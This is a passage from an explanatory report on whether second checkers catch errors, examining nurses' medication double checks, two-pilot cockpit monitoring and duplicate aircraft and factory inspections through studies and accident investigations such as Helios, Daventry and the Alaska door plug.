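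The time and money spent on double checks are clearer. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time (7.9 for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for others), not including the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The researchers estimated that second checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day at the hospital and cost 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### Why did the optional checks look better?

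The obvious explanation is that nurses asked for a second check when they had reason to want one. Those with less than two years' experience asked most often, which suggests that uncertainty played a part. A colleague who hears "I'm not sure about this dose" knows her answer matters, so the collective effort model predicts that she will try harder. She may also take requests more seriously if she gets few of them. Patient Safety Solutions criticizes the Sydney hospital's policy on similar grounds, because it required double checks for over two-thirds of all doses and so probably made them perfunctory.

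But the nurses' choices also make the comparison less reliable. They were more likely to double-check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who isn't rushed probably makes fewer errors anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but not for everything else that makes a shift hectic. The nurses' choices could also have hidden part of the benefit. If they asked for help with the doses they found hardest, then without a second check, those doses would have had more errors than the others.

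Priming can't explain the difference, since more than 98% of the optional double checks were primed too. The difference may be due to chance, which would produce a gap this wide between the odds ratios about three times in ten. The two intervals in the table also overlap a great deal. The study gives some evidence that optional checks help, but little evidence that they help more than required ones.

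### What the earlier trials found

Kruse and colleagues (1992) ran the largest trial, on three wards for elderly patients in Australia. Over 46 weeks, the wards switched between single and double checks while nurses gave 129,234 doses of oral, inhaled and topical drugs. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, which is 29% lower but a difference of less than one error per 1,000 doses. They also estimated that single checks would save 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so preventing one recorded error took about 20 hours.

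The trial identified errors through charts and incident reports, which probably explains why its error rates were hundreds of times lower than those in Sydney. If double checks also prevented errors that nobody recorded, the real cost per error prevented was much lower. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) describes other weaknesses in the trial. Error rates fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew about it, and the analysis treated doses given by the same nurse as unrelated.

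That second weakness can change a result. In a trial of insulin injections by Modic and colleagues (2016), double checks seemed to cut the odds of an error by 28%. After the researchers accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections, the reduction shrank to 15% and was no longer statistically significant. The trial also made double checks look better than they were, because nurses reported their own errors in the double-check group, while researchers searched the records for errors in the single-check group.

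Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, avoided this problem by planting errors in a simulation and watching whether nurses noticed them. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a drug that required either a single or a double check. With a single check, 9% noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% with a double check. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%.

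These pairs did better than the multiplication rule predicts. Two independent nurses who each notice an error 9% of the time should together catch it 17% of the time, and two who each notice it 54% of the time should catch it 79% of the time. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, since 9% and 33% represent two pairs and seven pairs. But Douglass and colleagues saw a plausible reason for the result. When a double check was required, a nurse who found the order confusing always discussed it with the other nurse, whereas nurses in the single-check group often dismissed their doubts. Conversation seems to have helped in this trial, although it is usually considered a threat to independence.

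Double-checking also did harm in some pairs, where the second nurse talked the first out of a justified concern. These second nurses tended to be older and more experienced. Another weakness of the trial was that the double-check group gave insulin while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may simply be more careful with insulin.

Koyama and colleagues found 13 relevant studies and rated only three as good. In the first, an observational study of 1,058 doses in Finland by Härkänen and colleagues (2015), double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. They counted the second, the trial by Douglass and colleagues, as showing no significant association. The third reported only how often nurses did the checks. No study measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm.

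### A test of independent checks

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a newer simulation that comes closest to testing social loafing among nurses. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs for two hours. They gave some sets of drugs after a single check and others after a properly independent double check, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the drug sets, creating 640 chances to detect one.

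The last column of this table gives the share of errors that two nurses would find if they missed them independently and each checked as well as a nurse working alone.

| Nurses' experience | Errors found, single check | Errors found, double check | Expected from two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Less than five years | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

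Overall, adding a second nurse helped, but only about half as much as the multiplication rule predicts. Double checks worked nearly as well as predicted for experienced nurses. They brought no improvement for nurses early in their careers, though the small drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance. Each double check added about five minutes per set of drugs.

The researchers looked for loafing by comparing what nurses found when checking alone with what they found as the first checker of a pair. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors alone, detecting 73% of errors compared with roughly 58% when they knew that a colleague would check after them. This is better evidence than most hospital studies offer because it includes nurses who knew they were working alone. However, it doesn't measure effort directly, and a junior nurse who finds fewer errors before a senior colleague's check may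 be trying less hard or may be reluctant to raise a doubt that the senior nurse could dismiss.

Loafing of this size can't explain the whole result. Two nurses who each find 58% of errors independently would find 82% together, and each nurse's rate would have to fall to 48% before the pair did no better than one nurse. So either the second checkers did worse than the first, or the two nurses tended to miss the same errors. The calculation is rough because pairs may have mixed nurses with different amounts of experience.

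Westbrook's article, which argues for ending mandatory double checks, makes them look worse than these figures do. It reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, but this evidently describes each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. Westbrook's stronger argument is that nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do independent checks on a busy ward.

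### What nurses say about sharing the job

In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Of these nurses, 94% were convinced of the benefits of their unit's double check. About half agreed that it meant sharing responsibility, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared.

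Knowing that a double check will follow could make nurses either more or less careful. Two-thirds of the nurses said they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because it must be dangerous. Models of shirking leave out the possibility that a rule can make people more careful by showing them where the risks are. But 28% of the nurses said the double check was often a superficial routine.

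Only 15% of the nurses admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said that some of their colleagues did. Both figures could be accurate, because everybody on a ward may know of the same careless nurse. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nurses overlook their own over-reliance. A safety officer in Halligan and colleagues' survey worried that each nurse relied more on the other's check than on their own.

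Deference can stop nurses from asking for a check, as well as from speaking up when they notice a mistake. Zhao and colleagues reviewed a study of 19 nurses at a New Zealand children's hospital, where junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for a check because they were afraid of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. Some had trouble finding a colleague they considered approachable or trustworthy.

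Nurses in one set of group interviews said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses involved, which resembles social compensation.

### Why nurses skip checks, and what changed that

Nurses often skip a check because nobody is available to do it. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as an obstacle, 83% staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% the lack of a second nurse. Zhao and colleagues also found reports of crowded medication rooms and of wards where skipping steps had become normal. Nurses in Dutch hospitals weighed the risk and skipped the check for drugs they knew well.

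Zhao and colleagues found only four evaluations of attempts to improve matters:

| Place | What the hospital did | Double checks before | Double checks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation wards, United States | Training, posters and stickers for the second nurse to sign | 35% | 72% |
| Children's radiology, United States | Reminders, weekly feedback and a check built into the routine pause before a procedure | 0% | 90% |
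| Large hospital, China | Strict procedure, barcodes and inspections | Not reported | 100% |
| Neonatal intensive care, Malaysia | Lectures, posters and a written procedure | 79% | 5% |

The collapse in Malaysia was only in the second nurse's check of the calculation. The researchers attributed it mainly to the difficulty of finding a free colleague and a reluctance to interrupt busy ones, problems that training can't fix. The radiology project caught four pump-programming errors without causing meaningful delays. It probably succeeded because staff did the check when they were already together.

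None of the four evaluations measured whether nurses checked independently or paid attention, so they can't show that any of these interventions reduces loafing. The Malaysian researchers watched nurses covertly, while the American rehabilitation wards counted signatures and the Chinese hospital relied on inspections and records. A sticker may have doubled the number of signatures without doubling careful checks.

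### Is it loafing?

Staff shortages explain skipped checks well, but they don't explain the Sydney result, because nurses there did some form of double check for over 93% of the doses that required one. Interruptions don't explain it either, because nurses completed about 60% of required double checks without interruption, and about the same share of single checks. Double checks may still cause errors elsewhere by pulling the second nurse away from other work. A third of the Swiss nurses said that being called away often distracted them.

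Nurses in Sydney spent over six minutes on each check, which suggests they did more than sign. But they may have spent some of that time waiting or talking, and nobody timed the same nurses checking a colleague's work without sharing responsibility for it. Time spent is the closest measure of effort in the ward studies, and it doesn't show whether nurses made less effort because they shared responsibility.

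Nearly all the checks were primed, which fits anchoring. Anchoring could also explain some of the missed errors in simulated resuscitations of children. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double check could have intercepted, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but didn't notice it, which could be due to anchoring or inattention. In the other 15, they apparently didn't check the step at all, so hearing the first answer wasn't the problem.

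Shared blind spots may matter more than any of these in Sydney. The researchers counted departures from hospital policy as errors, and about 40% of the doses that required a double check and received one had at least one error. Errors that common probably include habits the whole ward shared, and a nurse with the same habit won't object to it, however carefully she checks.

The simulation is therefore the best direct evidence for loafing, which appeared there mainly among less experienced nurses. Loafing is a plausible contributor on the wards, but researchers would need to log what each nurse examines, with and without a later check, to measure how much it contributes.

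### Dropping the second check

Some hospitals have stopped requiring double checks. Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, reviewed 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs given to 4,417 children over 40 months. They found that independent double checks made no difference to the number of medication errors staff reported. According to Westbrook, deaths and lengths of stay also didn't increase after the unit dropped the requirement.

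This suggests that serious harm was not frequent. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because staff report only a small fraction of them, and only about 1% to 4% of administration errors cause harm. A rare catastrophe that a second nurse would have prevented might not occur in 40 months on one unit.

Schwappach and colleagues cite a hospital where nurses strongly opposed single checks before these replaced double checks. A year and a half later, the nurses welcomed single checks and said they felt more confident and more accountable for the drugs they gave. This would be expected if double checks had weakened their sense of responsibility, although people also get used to new routines.

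A little evidence suggests that double checks do prevent errors. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, those that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked everything. But units with no double checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. The more selective units may have been better at noticing and reporting mistakes.

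ISMP still recommends independent double checks, but only for selected tasks. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP advises hospitals to decide which error to catch and whether a second person is the best way to catch it. Barcodes may be more reliable for confirming the patient and the drug, for instance, while a colleague may be better at spotting a wrongly programmed pump. Hospitals also use double checks to stop staff from stealing controlled drugs, but none of these studies tested whether this works.

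British researchers are preparing a trial of dropping double checks. The ISRCTN trial registry lists a feasibility study, SAM-I, which received ethical approval in June 2026 and will examine whether ward staff find the change workable and acceptable.

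## Why do pilots miss each other's errors?

Two airline pilots are supposed to check each other for the whole flight, whereas nurses come together for only a few minutes to double-check a drug. Pilots still miss many of each other's errors, some of which have led to fatal accidents. Studies of cockpits suggest several reasons. There is better evidence that first officers hesitate to correct captains than that pilots relax because a colleague is also watching.

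### How two pilots check each other

The pilot flying controls the aircraft, either by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments, the flight path and the pilot flying, and usually handles the radio. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain is always in command. The pilot monitoring may therefore be the other pilot's superior or subordinate.

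The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". American regulators adopted the new name in 2003, after safety specialists complained that airlines listed the radio and the landing gear among this pilot's main duties, but not monitoring (Becker, 2024, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*).

Pilots check each other in three main ways. The pilot monitoring makes callouts, such as "one thousand to go" when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. The pilots also cross-check, so when one enters a new altitude, the other confirms it on the display. They also run checklists together. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes the usual routine, in which the pilot monitoring reads out "landing gear", the pilot flying looks at the lights and answers "down, three green", and the pilot monitoring then looks too.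 Before most routine checklists, a pilot has already set or checked the same controls in a fixed sequence, so the checklist is a repeat check.

### What accident investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had found the crew at least partly at fault. Its report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), identified 302 errors. Seventy were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's error, and 31 of the 37 accidents involved at least one such failure. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged error was a cause of the accident. In 19 accidents, a failure to challenge came after the last error that caused the crash, when a challenge was often the crew's final chance to prevent it.

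Like other accident studies, this one leaves out most errors that a colleague caught in time, so it doesn't show how often pilots miss each other's errors in general.

The NTSB couldn't tell whether the silent pilots had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and said nothing. But bad tactical decisions went unchallenged more often than procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. Tactical decisions made up 22% of the original errors and 40% of the unchallenged ones, while procedural errors made up 31% and 16%.

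Most of the unchallenged bad decisions were failures to act, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. The NTSB suggested two reasons why first officers find these hard to challenge. Questioning a decision can seem like questioning the captain's authority, and there may be no obvious moment to speak up, because the captain could still act a few seconds later. In one accident, the captain failed to work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft, and the first officer did not voice his concern in time.

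### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights by three airlines to see how pilots check each other. He noted every deviation from written procedures that he could see, however trivial. Dismukes and Berman counted 899, or about 15 per flight. The crews probably deviated in well under 1% of the cases where they could have.

Somebody corrected only 18% of the deviations. The other pilot made 63% of those corrections, and so caught about one deviation in nine. The share corrected varied widely by type:

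| Deviation | Number seen | Number corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **All errors in operating the aircraft** | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Wrong settings on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Systems wrongly configured | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| **All deviations in using checklists** | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| **All deviations in monitoring** | 391 | 22 (6%) |
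| Late or missing callouts | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Missing cross-checks | 113 | 1 (1%) |

Pilots were evidently better at catching errors with visible consequences than lapses in checking. They may also have noticed many harmless deviations and let them pass. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Dismukes and Berman point out that a first officer who mentions every small lapse can make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so can discourage open communication.

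The overall figure of 18% therefore probably understates how often crews catch dangerous errors. Crews caught 36% of errors in an earlier study of airline flights and 63% in a simulator study. Also, many of the deviations in Berman's study could occur only with two pilots, because a pilot flying alone has nobody to make callouts to.

The most common lapse was missing the "one thousand to go" call, or making it only after an automatic chime had sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time. The chime is very reliable, so many pilots probably depended on it. But if somebody has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when the pilots need it.

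Berman also saw 11 unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft was, for example, too fast or not properly set up for landing. Eight crews continued past the point where their airline's rules required them to abandon the approach. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. Pilots monitoring omitted required callouts, and none told the pilot flying exactly what was wrong, for instance that the aircraft was 20 knots too fast. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the pilots monitoring may have assumed the pilot flying already knew, or may not have wanted to distract an overloaded colleague. Only the first explanation involves relying on the other pilot.

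### The Helios accident

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague. A cabin pressure switch was set to manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The pilots should have returned it to automatic.

According to the official investigation, as Dismukes and Berman summarise it, the pilots missed three chances to notice the switch before it was too late: while preparing the cockpit, during the checklist before starting the engines, and during the checklist after takeoff. The switch was in front of both pilots each time.

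Berman and Dismukes (2010), in the Flight Safety Foundation magazine article *Designing a Better Error Trap*, imagine how a competent pilot could make this mistake. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at a nearby dial for the landing altitude, sees that it is correct, and answers "Set". Berman and Dismukes also explain that the same horn warns of both low cabin pressure and a wrong setting for takeoff. Pilots hear it as a takeoff warning when they test the aircraft's systems before each flight.

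The Helios pilots apparently mistook the pressure warning for a takeoff warning. As the aircraft climbed through 16,000 feet, the captain radioed the company about that warning and a problem with equipment cooling, which was another effect of the low pressure. Passengers' oxygen masks dropped at 18,200 feet. Radio contact ended at 28,900 feet, and the autopilot levelled the aircraft at about 34,000. Greek fighter pilots intercepted it and saw one pilot, who seemed to be unconscious, but they could not see the other. After about three hours, the engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

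Each pilot may have trusted the other to check the switch, but this summary of the investigation contains no evidence that either did. Both could have missed the wrong setting because they expected the switch to be in its usual position. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing", and it can happen to a pilot working alone. Both pilots also seem to have misunderstood the same horn. The thin air then incapacitated them both, a common-mode failure that a second pilot in the same cabin could not protect against.

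Checklists had failed in a similar way before. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) examined 27 major American airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 that investigators had blamed mainly on the crew. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

### Do two people catch more automation failures?

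The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simplified flight simulator. In the experiment that *Automation* reports in detail, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. A computer told them when to respond to an event on the map or gauges, but it failed to mention six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told the students that the computer could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

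In each pair, one student acted as pilot, following the target and pressing all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared pairs with individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer failed to report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

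Someone who misses 1.85 out of six events misses 31% of them. If two such people worked independently, they would both miss about 10% of the events, or 0.6 out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected a benefit that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit half that size.

The result doesn't show that the students loafed, because nobody measured how much effort they put into monitoring. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, so they may have looked at the gauges less even if they were working as hard as they could. They also couldn't press the buttons, so a co-pilot who saw a problem had to tell the pilot in time. If the co-pilot said nothing or the pilot didn't listen, the pair's score would be the same as if neither had seen the problem.

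The computer could also mislead both students at once. In another of Skitka's experiments, people worked alone, with or without the computer's help. Those with help missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Trusting the computer therefore made people less vigilant even without a partner. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility tended to miss more events, much as diffusion of responsibility would predict if the computer were a colleague.

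In 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues published a parallel experiment they had run with professional pilots at NASA. The pilots, who worked in pairs, also missed some of the automation's mistakes. Skitka notes that none of them worked alone, so the experiment couldn't measure how much a second pilot helped. To detect loafing, researchers would have to log how often pilots look at their instruments alone and with a partner, as the Berlin psychologists logged checks in their simulated chemical plant.

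### Is it deference to the captain?

On Berman's flights, monitoring captains pointed out 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers pointed out only 12.1% of the captain's. Captains may have noticed more because they had more experience, or first officers may have kept quiet about what they saw.

When first officers were flying, though, they pointed out 8.5% of the monitoring captain's deviations, while captains who were flying pointed out 6.2% of the monitoring first officer's. Any reluctance among first officers to speak up may therefore apply mainly when the captain is flying.

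A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais (2020), which Becker describes, is better evidence that rank matters. They tested 62 airline pilots on an approach with a tailwind so strong that company rules required a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The displays showed the tailwind, and an accomplice of the researchers played the other pilot and stayed as neutral as possible. Only about half the pilots went around. Captains were significantly more likely than first officers to start a go-around when they were monitoring, but rank made no significant difference among the pilots who were flying.

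The result suggests that first officers found it harder to overrule someone else's approach, since a poorer understanding of the rule should have made them do worse when flying too. Becker's own surveys also found that pilots of all ranks were generally reluctant to take control from a colleague.

This reluctance may help explain why accidents happen more often with the captain flying. The captain was flying in over 80% of the NTSB's 37 accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) found the same tendency in 841 accidents and serious incidents from 2000 to 2020, despite decades of training in teamwork. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) reports on an Australian review which concluded that crews seem to perform better when the first officer flies.

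The accident counts probably exaggerate the effect. Captains may choose to take the controls themselves in bad weather, when accidents are more likely. Becker also counted the captain as the pilot flying when a captain took over from a first officer and then crashed, and in 55 cases where both pilots had used the controls at once. Becker could identify who was flying in only 841 of 2,293 events.

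The Australian researchers gave two reasons besides status. A captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions, and a less experienced first officer may lose track of the situation. By 1992, long before their review, one large European airline had the first officer fly the descent, which left the captain free to monitor.

### Workload, fatigue and reliance

Some pilots miss errors because they are doing something else. On one of Berman's flights, the captain called for a checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection. The first officer had to look down at the checklist when both pilots should have been looking outside. On another flight, a conversation distracted the captain from verifying a new altitude. Both lapses could happen even if neither pilot expected the other to catch the error.

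Fatigue seems to explain the original errors better than the failure to catch them. In the NTSB study, the half of the captains who had been awake for more than 12 hours made an average of 6.6 errors each, compared with 5.0 for the others. Crews that had been awake longer made more procedural and decision errors in particular.

Berman found that crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. We would expect the opposite if pilots relaxed because they trusted a familiar colleague. First-day crews flew 32% of the flights for which he knew whether it was the crew's first day together. In the NTSB study, 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known, or 73%, happened on the crew's first day together.

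This is evidence that complacency between familiar colleagues isn't the main problem, but pilots may also rely on strangers, because they know that any colleague has passed the same kinds of tests and is following the same procedures. When a pilot fails to glance at an instrument, it also usually leaves no trace, which makes loafing more likely. It is therefore plausible that pilots rely on each other, but none of these cockpit studies shows how much of the missed monitoring this causes.

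### The case for two pilots

On Berman's 60 flights, pilots corrected about 100 of their colleagues' deviations and only about 27 of their own. One first officer noticed that the captain had not turned on the engine igniters as the aircraft entered icy cloud. Another stopped a captain from shutting down an engine at the gate when the auxiliary power unit was out of service. A third challenged a ground controller's instruction that would have brought two aircraft nose to nose. Although most deviations went uncorrected, and a pilot flying alone might have caught some of these errors later, the second pilot was clearly useful.

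A second pilot can also take over if the first becomes ill. This benefit doesn't depend on close monitoring, because even an inattentive pilot can land the aircraft once he realises that his colleague has collapsed. But the benefit is lost if the same cause disables both pilots, as in the Helios accident.

Aircraft manufacturers have nevertheless explored leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, it could not sufficiently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the resting pilot being groggy when woken, and the loss of cross-checking.

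Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews too, although they also have jobs to protect. Air Line Pilot's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, from the main North American union, argues that replacing one pilot with a remote operator on the ground would slow routine procedures.

The European conclusion means that the change has not been proven safe, which is a weaker claim than that it would cause more accidents. About two-thirds of the deviations Berman saw happened before taxiing, during the climb or during the descent, when both pilots would still be in their seats. But errors in operating the aircraft were also common in cruise, and those were the errors that crews caught most often.

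## Do duplicate inspections catch faults in aircraft and factories?

Pilots who miss a colleague's error often get another chance to notice it a minute later, but a mechanic's mistake may stay hidden behind a panel until something breaks. Airlines therefore have a second person inspect some jobs before the aircraft flies. These inspections do catch faults. But in two failures that investigators examined closely, most of the checks that could have found the fault were never done, rather than done carelessly.

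### Which jobs need a second inspector?

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires each American airline to list the jobs that need a "required inspection", including any that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. The inspector must be trained and authorised for that inspection, and must not have done the work. Inspectors answer to a separate inspection unit, and only that unit's supervisors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, can overrule them. This rule offers some protection against deference.

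*Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016), from the European aviation regulator EASA, is more specific about the jobs. It says maintenance companies should assess the risks of work on flight controls, autopilots, engines, propellers and rotors, among other systems. The British regulator, the CAA, uses the same wording in its guidance on independent inspection, *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*.

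Both regulators explain what the second person should do. After work on a control system, for example, the inspector examines every part that the mechanic disconnected or disturbed to make sure it is correctly assembled and locked. The inspector then checks that the system moves freely through its full range and that the controls work in the right direction.

The person who did or supervised the job keeps full responsibility for it, and signs it off only after the inspector is satisfied. The work card identifies both people. This should discourage the first person from relaxing, because a colleague will see the work but won't share the blame for a mistake. The first person may reinspect their own work only if no other qualified person is available and nobody could have foreseen the shortage. A company that never assigned a second person to the shift can't use this exception.

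### How a signature comes to replace an inspection

Mechanics enclose much of their work as they go, so a signature is often the only remaining evidence that they completed a step. *Report on the incident to a Boeing 737-400, G-OBMM near Daventry* (1996), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, shows that a signature can be weak evidence. Like most of the industry, the airline, British Midland, had replaced quality control, in which specialist inspectors physically checked each stage of a job, with quality assurance, in which engineers certified most of their own work and a separate department audited the system.

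In practice, the auditors mostly examined paperwork, and they rarely worked at night, when airlines do much of their maintenance. Some didn't realise that their job included watching people work.

After the incident, British Midland looked into how its engineers had been doing one routine engine job. The manual required them to fit new rubber seals to a cover and then run the engine to check for oil leaks. They had taken fewer seals from the stores than the work required, so they must have been reusing old ones. Only about half of the engineers normally ran the engine. Yet the auditors had found nothing wrong, because they checked only a signed statement that the engineer had followed the manual.

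### The engines that lost their oil near Daventry

On 23 February 1995, a British Midland Boeing 737 took off from East Midlands Airport for Lanzarote. As it climbed, both engines lost nearly all their oil. The pilots diverted to Luton and shut down both engines during the landing roll. Nobody was hurt. Each engine had about 1.4 litres of oil left, out of a normal maximum of 17.

Staff had examined the turbines of both engines overnight with an optical probe. They had removed a cover from each gearbox so they could turn the engines by hand, and no one had put either cover back.

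The engineer who started the job had handed it over to the Controller, who managed another department's night shift. The Controller wanted to do the job because his authorisation for it would lapse without practice, although four of his five supervisors were absent that night. He examined the turbines, but he repeatedly had to deal with other problems, and he left a fitter to reassemble the engines. He then inspected the fitter's work, missed both covers and signed the aircraft's log.

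The Controller did this inspection badly and skipped the engine runs. His department also normally double-checked the paperwork, but this job belonged to the other department and came with that department's forms, so nothing triggered those checks.

Of these three failures, only the bad inspection could be a case of diluted vigilance, and even there other explanations seem more likely. The Controller had done this job only once in the previous year, and he relied on memory and old training notes. It was the end of the night, when people concentrate worst. The light under the engine cowlings measured less than 20 lux, a tenth of the level in his usual hangar, and the covers were grey against a grey gearbox. There is no sign that he expected anyone else to check the covers after him.

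The fitter is a better example of someone relying on a later check. The investigators thought he assumed that the Controller would correct any mistakes. They wrote that he seemed to have "relinquished all responsibility for his actions" and left that responsibility to his senior colleague. We would expect the first person in a sequential check to loaf in this way. But this is the investigators' interpretation. The fitter was also working without written instructions, so he may have forgotten the covers.

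Other people later saw signs that something was wrong. The pilots found circuit breakers open and asked an engineer about them. He had read in the log that the job was complete, so he told them it was probably an oversight. He mentioned to his shift leader only as the aircraft was leaving that the ignition breakers had been open too. The shift leader wondered how anyone could have run the engines with the ignition disabled. AAIB concluded that the signature, which was false, was the main reason nobody had questioned whether the aircraft was ready. The engineer's trust in it was understandable, because such signatures are nearly always correct.

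### The door plug that blew out over Oregon

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet, soon after takeoff from Portland. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the aircraft didn't need. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

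The events that led to this began with a missed repair, which a further inspection caught. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Five days later, a mechanic and a quality inspector, both contractors for the fuselage supplier Spirit AeroSystems, signed a record that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's own quality staff found that they were "just painted over". According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one he was working on that day. Spirit then declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing rejected them again.

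To replace the rivets, workers had to open the plug, which meant removing its bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record listing the steps for restoring the plug and the quality checks that had to follow, but nobody created one. Investigators could not find out who opened the plug on 18 September or who closed it the next day without the bolts. On the evening of 19 September, Boeing employees exchanged a photograph that happened to show the closed plug with bolts missing from all three visible positions.

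On 20 September, a Boeing quality inspector gave final approval for the inspection that had found the faulty rivets. She checked that colleagues had signed off every step of the rivet repair, but did not look at the aircraft. By then, interior panels covered the plug.

The inspection of the closed plug therefore never took place, because the record that should have triggered it didn't exist. No one inspected the plug, so an inspector relaxing because of other checks can't explain the failure. Adding a second inspector would not have helped either, because the missing record would have kept both away, making it a common-mode failure.

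People may still have relied on one another to write the record. Someone noted in the factory's message log on 17 September that a record had to be written before the plug was removed, and several managers were involved by then. This could be diffusion of responsibility, but the investigators had better evidence for other causes. The person who did the work usually wrote the record, and the worker who normally opened door plugs was on leave on 18 and 19 September. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were also hard to use, and staff had been failing to follow them properly for at least ten years.

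Boeing searched its paperwork and found 62 earlier cases in which workers had opened or removed such plugs, all with removal records. A search of paperwork could not show how often workers had opened a plug without leaving a record.

### Deming's objection to "200 percent inspection"

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers in Japan and the United States, thought that two inspections could be worse than one. In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, he called having two people inspect every item "200 percent inspection". He argued that each inspector depends on the other to do the job, and that divided responsibility leaves nobody responsible. He wanted manufacturers to improve their processes so that fewer faults arose, instead of relying on inspection.

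Deming argued from reasoning and his experience as a consultant, not from a controlled comparison of one inspector with two. According to the break-even calculation, two inspectors are usually less reliable than one only if both become much less careful. In the Berlin experiments on sequential checking, pairs found more faults than individuals.

British Midland similarly distrusted inspection. Its quality manual stated, "Inspection cannot achieve Quality, it can only ensure conformity." The airline made individual engineers responsible for the quality of their own work, which avoids divided responsibility. But the AAIB warned that one person's poor judgement can then jeopardise safety, especially at night, when few colleagues are around to notice.

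An accident at another airline in 1990 shows that a job can go badly wrong even when one person has sole responsibility for its quality. A maintenance manager replaced a windscreen alone, and 84 of the 90 bolts that held it in place were too small. The windscreen blew out in flight, and the captain was sucked halfway through the opening before the cabin crew caught hold of him.

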